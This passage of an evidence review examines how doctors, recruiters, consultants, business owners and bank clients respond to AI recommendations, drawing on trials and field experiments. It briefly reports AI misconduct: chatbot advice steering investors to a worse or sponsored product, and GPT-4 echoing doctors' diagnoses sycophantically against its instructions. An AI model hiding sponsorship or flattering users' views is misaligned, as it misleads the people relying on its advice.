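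Existing law covers some of this. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has generally required companies to tell people that they are talking to an AI, but users don't learn from this whose interests the AI serves. Greubel and colleagues explain that EU rules on investment services go further. If a firm's chatbot recommends a particular fund based on a customer's circumstances, the firm must generally act in the customer's best interests. These rules may not apply if the chatbot recommends only a provider, which is close to what the chatbot did in the experiment.

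In the United States, brokers can't meet their duty to retail customers through disclosure alone. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, has said that recommending the more expensive of two otherwise equal products is not in a customer's best interest. Outside finance, the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, has acted against a website that presented a ranking as objective without disclosing that companies had paid for their positions. Wu and colleagues think hiding sponsorship in a model's answers could break the same rules on deception.

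Greubel and colleagues want firms to screen out any product that is worse than an available equivalent in every outcome, unless they can document why it suits a particular customer. This rule would exclude the worse fund in their experiment, but not a sponsored book that a reader might have enjoyed slightly less than another. They also suggest that low customer satisfaction could trigger an audit. But investors in their experiment rated the neutral chatbot's advice 3.75 out of 5 when it promoted the worse fund and 4.08 when it promoted the better one, so many badly advised customers would probably not complain.

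## How do clinicians respond to model-written recommendations?

In the first prominent trial, access to GPT-4 did not clearly improve doctors' diagnoses. This was discouraging, because doctors ought to use a chatbot's medical advice better than the public does. They know which symptoms matter and have a diagnosis of their own to compare with the chatbot's. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to diagnose up to six cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and the other half had only the usual resources. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases.

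### Good advice that doctors left unused

For each case, doctors listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored every part without knowing who had written the answer. Thorough answers therefore earned more points, so a score of 92% doesn't mean that GPT-4 named the right disease in 92% of cases.

All 22 surviving transcripts show that the doctors consulted the chatbot. So either GPT-4 gave them worse answers than it gave the researchers, or it gave them good answers that they didn't use. Both are plausible. The researchers had refined their prompt over several attempts, while five of the 25 doctors with GPT-4 had never used a language model. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, both problems occurred among members of the public. Goh and colleagues did not measure either one. *Augmentation or erosion?*,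 a 2026 review, lists poor prompting, attachment to a first diagnosis and dismissal of correct suggestions as possible explanations, and notes that none has been tested.

The same group's next trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, had a better result. In it, 92 doctors described how they would treat the patients in five cases. Treatment decisions often have no single right answer. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that the doctors with GPT-4 still did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

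The two trials used the same version of ChatGPT and started a day apart, so a better model can't explain the improvement. Doctors may find it easier to add a good suggestion to a treatment plan than to give up a diagnosis. But the results may not conflict. The confidence interval in the diagnosis trial ran from −4 to +8 points, and by a rough calculation, chance could easily explain the 4.5-point gap between the two estimates.

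*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; expanded 2026) provides more direct evidence of unused advice, from an experiment with a much newer model, GPT-5.4. In it, 101 American generalists wrote plans for cases adapted from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Each doctor handled two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. A panel of physicians, mostly specialists, had already rated how much good or harm each possible action would do.

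The doctors wrote better plans with GPT-5.4 than without it, but still scored lower than many AI systems working alone. They exchanged an average of 1.8 rounds of messages with it per case and left many of its appropriate recommendations out of their plans. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 suggested to them, including the bad suggestions, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and GPT-5.4's answers. So the doctors must have contributed something useful that was missing from the model's answers.

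Some of these omissions may matter less than the scores suggest. A language model did the grading, and it often counted an action as missing when the doctor had implied it but not written it down. Many omissions, by both models and doctors, concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might do in practice without writing them into a plan.

### Who answers first

A doctor can read the model's answer before forming an opinion or afterwards, as a second opinion. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, using the cases and scoring system from the 2023 diagnosis trial. They used a long system prompt to instruct GPT-4 to analyse the case independently, list where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor, and criticise each proposed diagnosis.

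Of the 70 doctors, 27 saw the model's analysis first. The other 43 wrote their own answers, pasted them into the chat along with the case, and could then revise them.

| Trial | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, model first (averages) | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first (averages) | 75% | 82% | 87% |

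The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (confidence interval about −2 to +8). Doctors who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most affect a patient, but this interval was also wide (1 to 16).

Everett and colleagues suggest that doctors who see the model's answer first may anchor on it, meaning that they start from that answer and adjust too little. Anchoring will usually help doctors when the model scores higher than they do, but it would do harm if the model's answer were wrong.

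The model also anchored on the doctors' answers, despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's 48% of the time when the doctor answered first, compared with 3% when the model did. The researchers connect this to sycophancy. Doctors may mistake the repetition of their own diagnoses for independent confirmation.

When clinicians answer before seeing AI advice, researchers can compare their answers before and after it. After the AI's second opinion, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. No group reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the changes may have come from reconsidering the case.

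Everett and colleagues credit their design for producing larger gains than the 2023 trial, since GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both. There are also simpler explanations. The doctors in the later trial had more experience with chatbots, and a facilitator showed them how to paste in the whole case. The model therefore rarely lacked information, which may have mattered as much as its comparison of the two opinions.

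### When the recommendation is wrong

Automation bias is a professional's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) tested for it among 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered writing prompts and critically evaluating a model's answers.

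The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received them unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

| | Unchanged recommendations | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 percentage points |
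| Right diagnosis ranked first | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 percentage points |

These averages include three cases in which both groups received the same advice. If the errors affected only the other three, doctors scored about 28 points lower on reasoning in those cases and were about 37 percentage points less likely to rank the right diagnosis first.

The 14-point loss can't be attributed to automation bias alone, because the comparison group had correct advice. Doctors who received a wrong recommendation may have done worse because it misled them or because they lacked the correct advice that the others had. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a seminar announcement from the Saudi university KAUST, describes the loss as relative to unassisted doctors, but every group in this trial received recommendations. Measuring how much the wrong advice misled doctors would require a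 group that received none.

The trial also can't show whether the course made the doctors more careful, since all of them had taken it. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial of 60 doctors in Pakistan, has the same limitation. KAUST attributes a gain of 27.5 points to training in AI literacy, but all 60 doctors had received training, so the trial doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of having a model to consult.

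However, doctors are selective about which wrong advice they accept. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries answer 16 questions each. After each answer, the doctors saw a recommendation from CORA, an AI system that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. They rated whether each cited source supported CORA's answer and then gave a final answer.

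Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When a doctor was wrong and CORA was right, the doctor switched to CORA's answer 64% of the time. When the doctor was right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 65% of the time. These rates depended heavily on what the doctors thought of the citations:

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
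|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 76.9% | 34.0% |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 34.8% | 92.0% |

Citations often helped doctors check CORA's answers. CORA was right on 93% of the questions for which most of the doctors found a supporting source, compared with 66% of the others. But doctors who thought a source supported a wrong answer usually gave up their own correct one.

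That last result rests on only 23 decisions, and the researchers did not randomly assign supportive citations. The citations may have persuaded the doctors, but doctors who already found CORA's answer convincing may also have rated its citations more generously.

### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

All these doctors worked on written cases, but clinicians at Penda Health, a network of 16 primary care clinics in Nairobi, have used recommendations from a model-based tool, AI Consult, while treating patients. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship and can diagnose and prescribe independently. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) about a baby whose heart defect she thinks she would have missed without the tool. Her account can't show how often AI Consult changes a decision.

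In the first version of AI Consult, clinicians had to click a button to ask GPT-4o for feedback. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) found that they did so in 47% of visits between July and September 2024. Doctors then reviewed 1,469 of these consultations and judged nearly all of the advice to be consistent with local guidelines, but clinicians had made no changes in response to it in 62% of the consultations.

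The advice contained potentially harmful recommendations in 115 consultations, and in 67 of these the recommendations appeared at least partly in the final notes. Reviewers had safety concerns about the clinician's initial notes in 547 consultations, and the tool removed or reduced a risk in 118. Clinicians therefore seemed more willing to adopt harmful advice than to use advice that could have made their plan safer. The study had no control group, so some clinicians may have been planning to do the same harmful thing anyway. Follow-up reviews found no patient who had suffered as a result.

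Penda then redesigned the tool to run without clinicians having to ask for it. Whenever a clinician finishes a section of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, GPT-4o checks the notes and returns a colour. Green means no concerns, yellow shows a bell that the clinician can click or ignore, and red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can still leave the decision unchanged.

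*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) evaluated this version in 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave access to about half of the clinicians, chosen at random. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the 108 doctors who judged the quality of care in a random sample of 5,666 visits. The doctors did not know which clinicians had used AI Consult.

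After a first month in which staff got used to the tool, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. Based on a calculation from the published figures, about 29% of visits had a diagnostic error instead of 35%, and about 49% had a treatment error instead of 57%.

These rates are high partly because the reviewers counted incomplete care, such as missing follow-up instructions, as well as wrong prescriptions. The reviewers often disagreed about what was an error, with agreement scores of 0.22 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement. They also saw only the written notes, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer ones, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. The largest reduction, 32%, was in errors in taking the patient's history, where a fuller note would make the most difference.

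### Getting clinicians to act on alerts

AI Consult also ran silently for the clinicians without access, so the researchers could compare the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert in each group. At first, this share was 35 to 40% in both groups, which suggests that clinicians with access often didn't see the alerts or didn't act on them.

Penda's managers responded by appointing an enthusiastic colleague in each clinic to coach the others, discussing real cases in which an alert had helped, and showing clinicians how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with access and stayed at 40% among those without it. The tool's effect on most errors grew too:

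| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's history | 17% | 32% |
| Tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

Coaching may not explain all of the improvement. During the first month, engineers also made the tool faster and changed its prompts to reduce unnecessary alerts, and clinicians needed time to get used to it. No group used the improved tool without coaching, so the effect of coaching can't be separated from these other changes.

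Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts to avoid some mistakes before the tool could warn them. The share of visits in which the first check of any section came back red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with access, while it stayed between 45% and 50% among those without access.

The alerts took time to deal with. Clinicians with AI Consult spent a median of 16.4 minutes on each visit, compared with 13.0 minutes for those without it. Some complained that the advice kept changing or included drugs that were not available locally. Still, every clinician with access who answered a survey said the tool improved the care they gave. More than a third did not respond.

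### Did patients recover more often?

When called eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients whose clinicians did not have it. This difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not answer the call. Penda found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. Staff reported some cases as safety concerns, and two of those patients died, one in each group. AI Consult had generated red alerts in both cases that might have helped, but the clinician in the group without the tool had no access to them, and the other clinician may not have seen them.

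A trial designed to measure patient outcomes followed within days. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 Penda clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and tracked 9,691 patients. The research team included Penda staff but nobody from OpenAI. Their main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed more urgent care or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis.

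Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, though the true effect could range from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. They had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so the results make a very large benefit unlikely but don't rule out a modest one.

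Reviewers who read 2,000 records were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and an appropriate treatment plan when the clinician had AI Consult. Better plans may have left the main result unchanged because most patients in primary care recover anyway, and clinics can't control whether patients take their medicine. The control group may also have benefited from the tool. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the control group had probably learned from AI Consult's alerts.

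Clinicians also used only part of the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of the recommendations as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the recommendations fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The experts judged the clinician's response justified in only 28.4% of cases. Unlike in the earlier study, the researchers added no incentives for clinicians to use the tool.

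### Why the results differ

How much advice helps depends on how often the model is right when the clinician is wrong. In the dermatology study, doctors switched to CORA's answer in 64.3% of the cases where that would correct a mistake, and abandoned their own answer in 35.4% of the cases where they should have kept it. At those rates, advice improves accuracy if chances to correct a mistake are more than 0.55 times as common as chances to be misled (35.4 / 64.3). They were 3.6 times as common in that study (171 versus 48), which is why accuracy rose so much. Qazi and colleagues made chances to be misled far more common by planting errors in half the cases. Such chances are also relatively common for specialists who are more accurate than the model.

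How advice reaches clinicians affects whether they use it. With a chatbot, a busy doctor has to describe the case, read a long reply and copy the useful parts into a plan. AI Consult reads the notes and interrupts only when it detects a serious problem. It can do this because it is part of the clinic's record system, unlike the chatbots in the American trials. But an interruption makes clinicians look at the advice, not necessarily act on it. In the first month at Penda, clinicians left many alerts unresolved.

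Training can also make clinicians either more or less likely to follow a model's recommendations. The course in Pakistan taught doctors to question a model's answers, which should reduce overreliance. Penda's coaching encouraged clinicians to resolve red alerts, which reduces underreliance. But a clinician whose manager tracks unresolved alerts has a reason to comply even when an alert is wrong. Experts rated only about 4% of the red-alert recommendations in the later trial as unsafe or inappropriate, so encouraging clinicians to follow them probably prevents more errors than it causes, though the same coaching could do harm with a less accurate model.

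## How do recruiters, consultants, business owners and advised clients respond?

Most companies that use AI to screen job applicants leave the final decision to a person, who is supposed to catch the software's mistakes. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. They tested whether people correct recommendations that favour one race, and found that people mostly copied the bias.

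### Screening job applicants

The researchers recruited 575 US adults online rather than professional recruiters, and 528 provided usable data. In each round, a participant read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Two candidates were White and two belonged to one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). These four were about equally qualified, so anyone who picked three of them had to favour one group. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded rounds in which a participant chose that candidate. Names and memberships, such as a post in a Black Student Union, signalled each candidate's race.

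The researchers simulated the language model recommendations used in the experiment, but they based the "moderate" level of bias on real models. They had three language models rank résumés by how closely they matched the job description, and then counted the White candidates in the top tenth. For high-status jobs such as nurse practitioner, White candidates took 84% of these places when they competed with Black candidates, 77% with Asian candidates and 61% with Hispanic candidates. Other simulated recommendations reversed these rates or, at the extreme, included both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

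Each participant completed one round without recommendations, then three with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased ones in random order. These are the results for high-status jobs:

| Recommendations | Share favouring White candidates | Participants who chose more White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
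| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards the other group | 0% | 9% |

Severe bias in the advice moved people's choices by about 40 percentage points in either direction. People followed it even when it contradicted the stereotype linking White people with high-status jobs, so a biased system could reduce existing inequalities as well as reinforce them. For low-status jobs such as housekeeper, their choices matched the bias about 85% of the time when it was severe.

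The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that people followed severe bias about 90% of the time, not nearly always. It says this indicates that any awareness of the bias was too weak to cancel it. But some participants may simply have preferred a particular résumé.

Participants also lost nothing by following the AI, because the candidates it recommended were as good as the others. The experiment shows that a recommendation can sway a choice between similar candidates, but not that people would reject a clearly better applicant on an AI's advice. Each participant also saw only one severely biased list, while a recruiter who sees hundreds might notice the pattern. Still, employers with many qualified applicants probably make a lot of close decisions, and a small bias in each can add up to discrimination.

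### What reduced the bias

About half the participants took an implicit association test before screening résumés, and the rest took it afterwards. In this test, people sort words and pictures as fast as they can, and their speed is meant to show how strongly they associate race with social status. Many employers use such tests in unconscious bias training. Taking the test first raised participants' preference for Black and Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs by about 13%.

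The evidence for this remedy is weak, although Wilson and colleagues present it as promising. No direct comparison between people who took the test first and those who took it later was statistically significant. The researchers also found no sign that the effect depended on which recommendations people saw. The test may therefore have changed which candidates people preferred without making them rely less on the AI.

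People's test scores, hiring experience and knowledge of AI in recruitment did not help to predict their choices. Their opinion of the recommendations mattered in some cases. Those who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only about 4 points when severe bias followed the usual stereotype, but by 49 points when it went against the stereotype. The researchers suggest that a familiar bias is easier to spot and resist. This analysis was exploratory, and participants gave their opinions after screening. An earlier experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, which the paper cites, supports the researchers' explanation, since people relied less on a biased AI when they noticed its bias.

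Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a human to take part in high-stakes decisions do not solve the problem. The researchers could not test this on real hiring decisions because companies almost never share such data. However, *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters did worse at screening résumés when they trusted a high-performing AI too much. This resembles the automation bias that researchers have looked for in doctors.

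### A business case that GPT-4 got wrong

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports a similar problem in a study of 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked on a business case that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. They had to recommend which of a company's brands to back, using a spreadsheet and interview notes with details that changed what the figures seemed to show.

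About 84% of the consultants without AI gave the right recommendation, compared with 60 to 70% of those with GPT-4. A short lesson on how to write prompts did not help. But on product-development tasks that suited the model, consultants with GPT-4 worked faster and wrote better answers. The "jagged frontier" in the title refers to this unevenness. The model can do one task well and another badly even when both look equally hard to a consultant, so it is difficult to know when to distrust it.

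As a measure of harm, the result is now mainly historical, because current models would probably solve that case. Consultants who use newer models may lose more by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice, as the doctors who used GPT-5.4 did.

### GPT-4 as a business adviser in Kenya

Few business decisions have a known right answer, but researchers can check whether a business earns more after receiving advice. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues did this with 640 small business owners in Kenya in 2023. The owners were 26 years old on average, and many sold food, clothes or farm produce.

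The researchers randomly gave 322 owners access to a GPT-4-based assistant through WhatsApp. The 318 owners in the control group received links to business training guides, which the researchers expected to have little effect. In the system prompt, the researchers instructed the assistant to act as a mentor to Kenyan entrepreneurs, avoid expensive or high-tech solutions, and answer each question with three to five strategies that were easy to carry out. Owners could type a number to learn more about a strategy. The researchers warned owners that the advice might be wrong or unhelpful and encouraged them to think carefully about what to implement.

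All the owners reported their revenue and profits three times before the assistant became available and four times afterwards, over about three months. The researchers combined these figures into one measure of performance. They also compared owners whose businesses started in the top half on this measure with those in the bottom half.

The later version of the paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the assistant had no significant average effect on revenue and profits. But the weaker businesses did nearly 10% worse because of it, while the stronger ones may have done more than 15% better.

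The loss is better established than the gain. After correcting for the number of tests, Otis and colleagues report a p-value of 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain. A p-value is the probability of seeing a result at least this large if there were no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The p-value for the difference between the two groups is also 0.02. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' account for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, leaves out the uncertainty and states that the assistant raised the stronger group's revenues and profits by 15%.

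The article also reports that 80% of the owners had never used ChatGPT or a similar tool, but the paper's appendix shows that 36% used ChatGPT at least once a week. If the appendix is right, many owners in the control group could get similar advice elsewhere. The experiment would then measure the effect of this particular assistant, and could understate the effect of AI advice compared with no AI advice.

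### Why the same advice helped some and hurt others

Owners of weaker and stronger businesses used the assistant in much the same way. Among those who sent it questions, the median number of messages was nine in the weaker group and eight in the stronger, and the median owner in each received 15 pieces of advice. The two groups asked about similar subjects and received similar suggestions, so the researchers looked at what the owners did next.

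In the surveys, owners described the changes they had made to their businesses:

| Mentioned discounts or advertising | Control group | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker businesses | 41% | 53% |
| Stronger businesses | 55% | 50% |

Only the increase among weaker businesses was statistically significant. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the assistant gave everyone both generic suggestions, such as lowering prices, and more specific ideas. Owners of weaker businesses more often acted on the generic ones, which cut their margins or raised their costs without bringing in enough new customers.

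Stronger owners found changes that fitted their businesses. One who ran a cybercafe started renting out gaming accessories. A car-wash owner introduced a popular new detergent and sold cold drinks to waiting customers, and another owner found a source of power for blackouts. The survey answers also offer some support for this pattern. With the assistant, stronger owners used about 20% more uncommon words, such as "detergent" and "headphones", to describe their changes, while weaker owners showed no increase.

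The researchers conclude that owners with better judgement gain more from the assistant. Suppose it suggests a price cut that would lower profits by 8% and a new product that would raise them by 12%. If one owner cuts prices and another launches the product, they have each followed one suggestion, but their changes in profit differ by 20 percentage points. The role of judgement would also explain why weaker workers often gain most from AI in narrower tasks, such as drafting emails, where they can use its output almost unchanged and have few options to choose between.

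The table complicates this explanation. In the control group, stronger owners mentioned discounts or advertising more often than weaker ones did, while with the assistant both groups mentioned them about equally often. So discounts and advertising can't be bad for every business. A shop with healthy margins may afford a discount that would ruin a struggling one. The measure also counts a free post on social media the same as a price cut. Weaker owners may therefore have lost money partly because ordinary changes were riskier for them, not only because they chose badly.

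The weaker owners also did not lose money by following more of the advice overall than stronger owners did. Owners were more likely to use words from the assistant's answers when describing their changes, even after accounting for the words in their questions, and this link was about a quarter stronger among stronger businesses. Access to the assistant also made stronger owners about 10 percentage points more likely to mention it when describing their changes, and weaker owners 2 points more likely.

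The researchers grouped owners by past revenue and profits, not by a direct measure of judgement. Revenue and profits also depend on savings, location and luck. Savings could matter because an owner has to buy gaming accessories before renting them out. Random assignment shows the assistant affected the two groups differently, but not which difference between the groups was responsible. The follow-up was also short, so it could have missed later benefits from advertising.

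### Advice that reaches a client through a banker

Recruiters, consultants and shop owners see an AI's recommendation and decide for themselves, but clients of a bank or law firm may receive it through a professional. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow human oversight. In a field experiment at one of Germany's largest savings banks, Yang and colleagues tested how a professional's involvement affects the client.

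The AI was a neural network rather than a language model. It had learned from about a million past loans to predict whether a borrower would fail to repay. It used seven facts, including the borrower's income and the interest rate, and was right 73% of the time in tests. In the first stage, 27 bankers assessed loans on their own, saw the AI's risk ratings and could then revise their recommendations. These agreed with the AI's about 59% of the time before the bankers saw its ratings and 70% afterwards. The final recommendations were about as accurate as the AI's.

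In autumn 2021, 130 of the bank's customers considered ten real loans, with €100 to invest in each. They decided whether to invest, received advice, and decided again. At least a tenth of the customers would receive the proceeds of one randomly drawn decision. The researchers randomly assigned the customers to receive the AI's advice, advice from a banker who had used the AI, or the same banker's advice with no mention of AI.

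Customers' final decisions matched the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when it came from a banker who had used the AI than when it came from the AI alone (95% confidence interval about 6 to 25). Telling customers that the banker had used AI made no detectable difference. Customers therefore seemed to be responding to the presence of a person rather than to the combined skills of banker and machine.

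Part of the gap may come from the researchers telling customers that the banker's pay gave no incentive to mislead them, but not saying the same about the AI. The researchers later ran an online experiment with similar descriptions and identical advice for everyone. Among the 87 people they analysed, involving a banker raised agreement with the advice by 7.1 points, less than half the original estimate. People recruited online may also respond differently from customers in a branch.

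Participants in the online experiment expected an AI to be right about 70% of the time, on average, and a banker less often. Yang and colleagues attribute the effect to emotional trust, meaning that people feel more comfortable relying on an advisor when a human is involved. People who reported more of this trust followed the advice more, but they reported it after making their decisions, so following the advice may have affected their answers.

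The researchers also emphasise that the banker mattered more for riskier loans, with an estimated effect of 21 points, compared with 9 for safer ones. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that this difference could be due to chance.

These results seem to conflict with the investment experiments by Musso and Kappes, in which AI advice influenced people about as much as human advice. But the German bank's AI gave only a risk rating and a recommendation, and customers could not ask it questions. In the fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, people could talk to the AI, and it influenced their choices more than paid lay advisors did. Adding a banker might therefore increase a modern chatbot's influence less than it increased that of the bank's system.

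### Would a banker help clients reject bad advice?

In the field experiment, the researchers did not compare how customers responded to right and wrong recommendations, so we cannot tell whether customers rejected bad advice more often than good advice. The simplest comparison covers the four loans for which the AI and the banker gave identical advice, which customers followed 79.2% of the time when a banker was involved and 68.3% of the time when it came from the AI alone. All four recommendations were right, so this comparison does not include any bad advice.

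If people follow a banker because they feel more comfortable, they will probably follow bad advice more often too. Suppose the banker's involvement raises agreement by 15.5 points whether the advice is right or wrong. Each additional match is then a good decision when the advice is right and a bad one when it is wrong. The advice in the experiment was right for seven of the ten loans, so the share of good decisions would change by:

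15.5 × (0.70 − 0.30) = +6.2 percentage points

With advice that is right only 40% of the time, the change would be:

15.5 × (0.40 − 0.60) = −3.1 percentage points

Yang and colleagues report that customers' payoffs were 45% higher when a banker was involved. They calculated this using logarithms, which give a lot of weight to the few investments that pay back almost nothing, so the average gain in euros was probably much smaller. They also warn that involving a person could lead customers to rely too much on poor advice.

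That warning is more serious if the professional doesn't correct the AI. The bankers changed some of its recommendations without making them more accurate overall, yet their involvement made customers more willing to follow the advice. If a professional copied a biased or mistaken recommendation, as many participants did in the hiring experiment, the review could reassure clients even though it hadn't caught the error.

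## What helps people use model-written recommendations well?

A professional who reviews an AI's recommendations protects clients by rejecting bad ones but can harm them by rejecting good ones. Researchers have tried to improve these decisions with remedies that range from showing a one-line warning to making people answer before they see the advice. Several of these remedies make people follow advice less often, whether it is right or wrong, so they reduce overreliance but risk increasing underreliance.

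### The trade-off in numbers

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared three ways to help people use a model's advice well. Their 400 participants answered two difficult logic questions from the US law school entrance test, read advice from GPT-4o that was wrong about half the time, and answered again.

Some participants got the ordinary advice. Others got the same advice with a disclaimer, which told them to verify it because the model might not know their full situation. In another version, the researchers highlighted the words that the model had been least sure of when it generated them. In the last version, GPT-4o argued for an answer without stating it, so people had to work out which option it meant. The table covers cases in which the advice differed from the person's first answer:

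| Advice | Took right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 44% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| With the answer left out | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting words and leaving out the answer both reduced overreliance. They also seem to have increased underreliance, although that could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer clearly made people better at choosing which advice to take. With it, they were 1.6 times as likely to take right advice as wrong advice, compared with 1.2 times without it.

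Whether a remedy helps overall depends on how often the advice is right. If it is right in a share q of the cases where it conflicts with the person's first answer, the share of good decisions is:

q × (share of right advice taken) + (1 − q) × (share of wrong advice rejected)

When 50% of the model's recommendations are correct, highlighting raises the share of good decisions from 55% to 57%. When 90% are correct, it lowers the share from 64% to 53%. Highlighting stops helping when the model's accuracy reaches about 56%, and leaving out the answer stops helping at about 70%. These estimates assume that people would behave the same way with a more accurate model, and that both kinds of mistake matter equally.

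The same participants also estimated how many beans were in a jar, and none of the remedies made them better at choosing when to follow the advice. When the researchers removed the final step of the model's calculation, only 67% of people moved towards good advice at all, compared with 91% of those who saw the full calculation. Many probably didn't want to do the arithmetic. People also rated the advice less helpful with each of the three remedies, which gives companies a reason not to adopt them.

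### Warnings

The warning that ChatGPT shows users had less effect than Bo and colleagues' disclaimer. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) had 186 medical students diagnose three cases and then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for a different diagnosis. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

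The students used the advice so little that a warning could not have reduced their use of it by much. The estimate is also imprecise, since the warning could have halved the odds of switching or doubled them. The researchers made every case ambiguous between two diagnoses, so the trial can't show whether the warning helped anyone reject wrong advice.

Bo and colleagues' disclaimer may have worked better because it gave people a reason to check, but it improved choices on only one of their two tasks. They also point out that people may learn to ignore a message that never changes.

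A warning can lower trust without changing behaviour. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment that taught people to be wary of AI as a source of information. They trusted it less afterwards, but its false claims influenced their reasoning as much as before.

### Stated uncertainty

People respond strongly to how sure an AI sounds. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), participants relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% when it began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% when it began "I'm completely sure it's". Expressions of doubt can therefore reduce overreliance if the model uses them mostly when it is wrong, but they will cause underreliance if it also uses them when it is right.

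Whether the AI expresses uncertainty in the first person also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. The first-person version raised people's accuracy on medical questions from 64% to 73%. People without any AI still did slightly better, at 74%, because half of the AI's answers were wrong.

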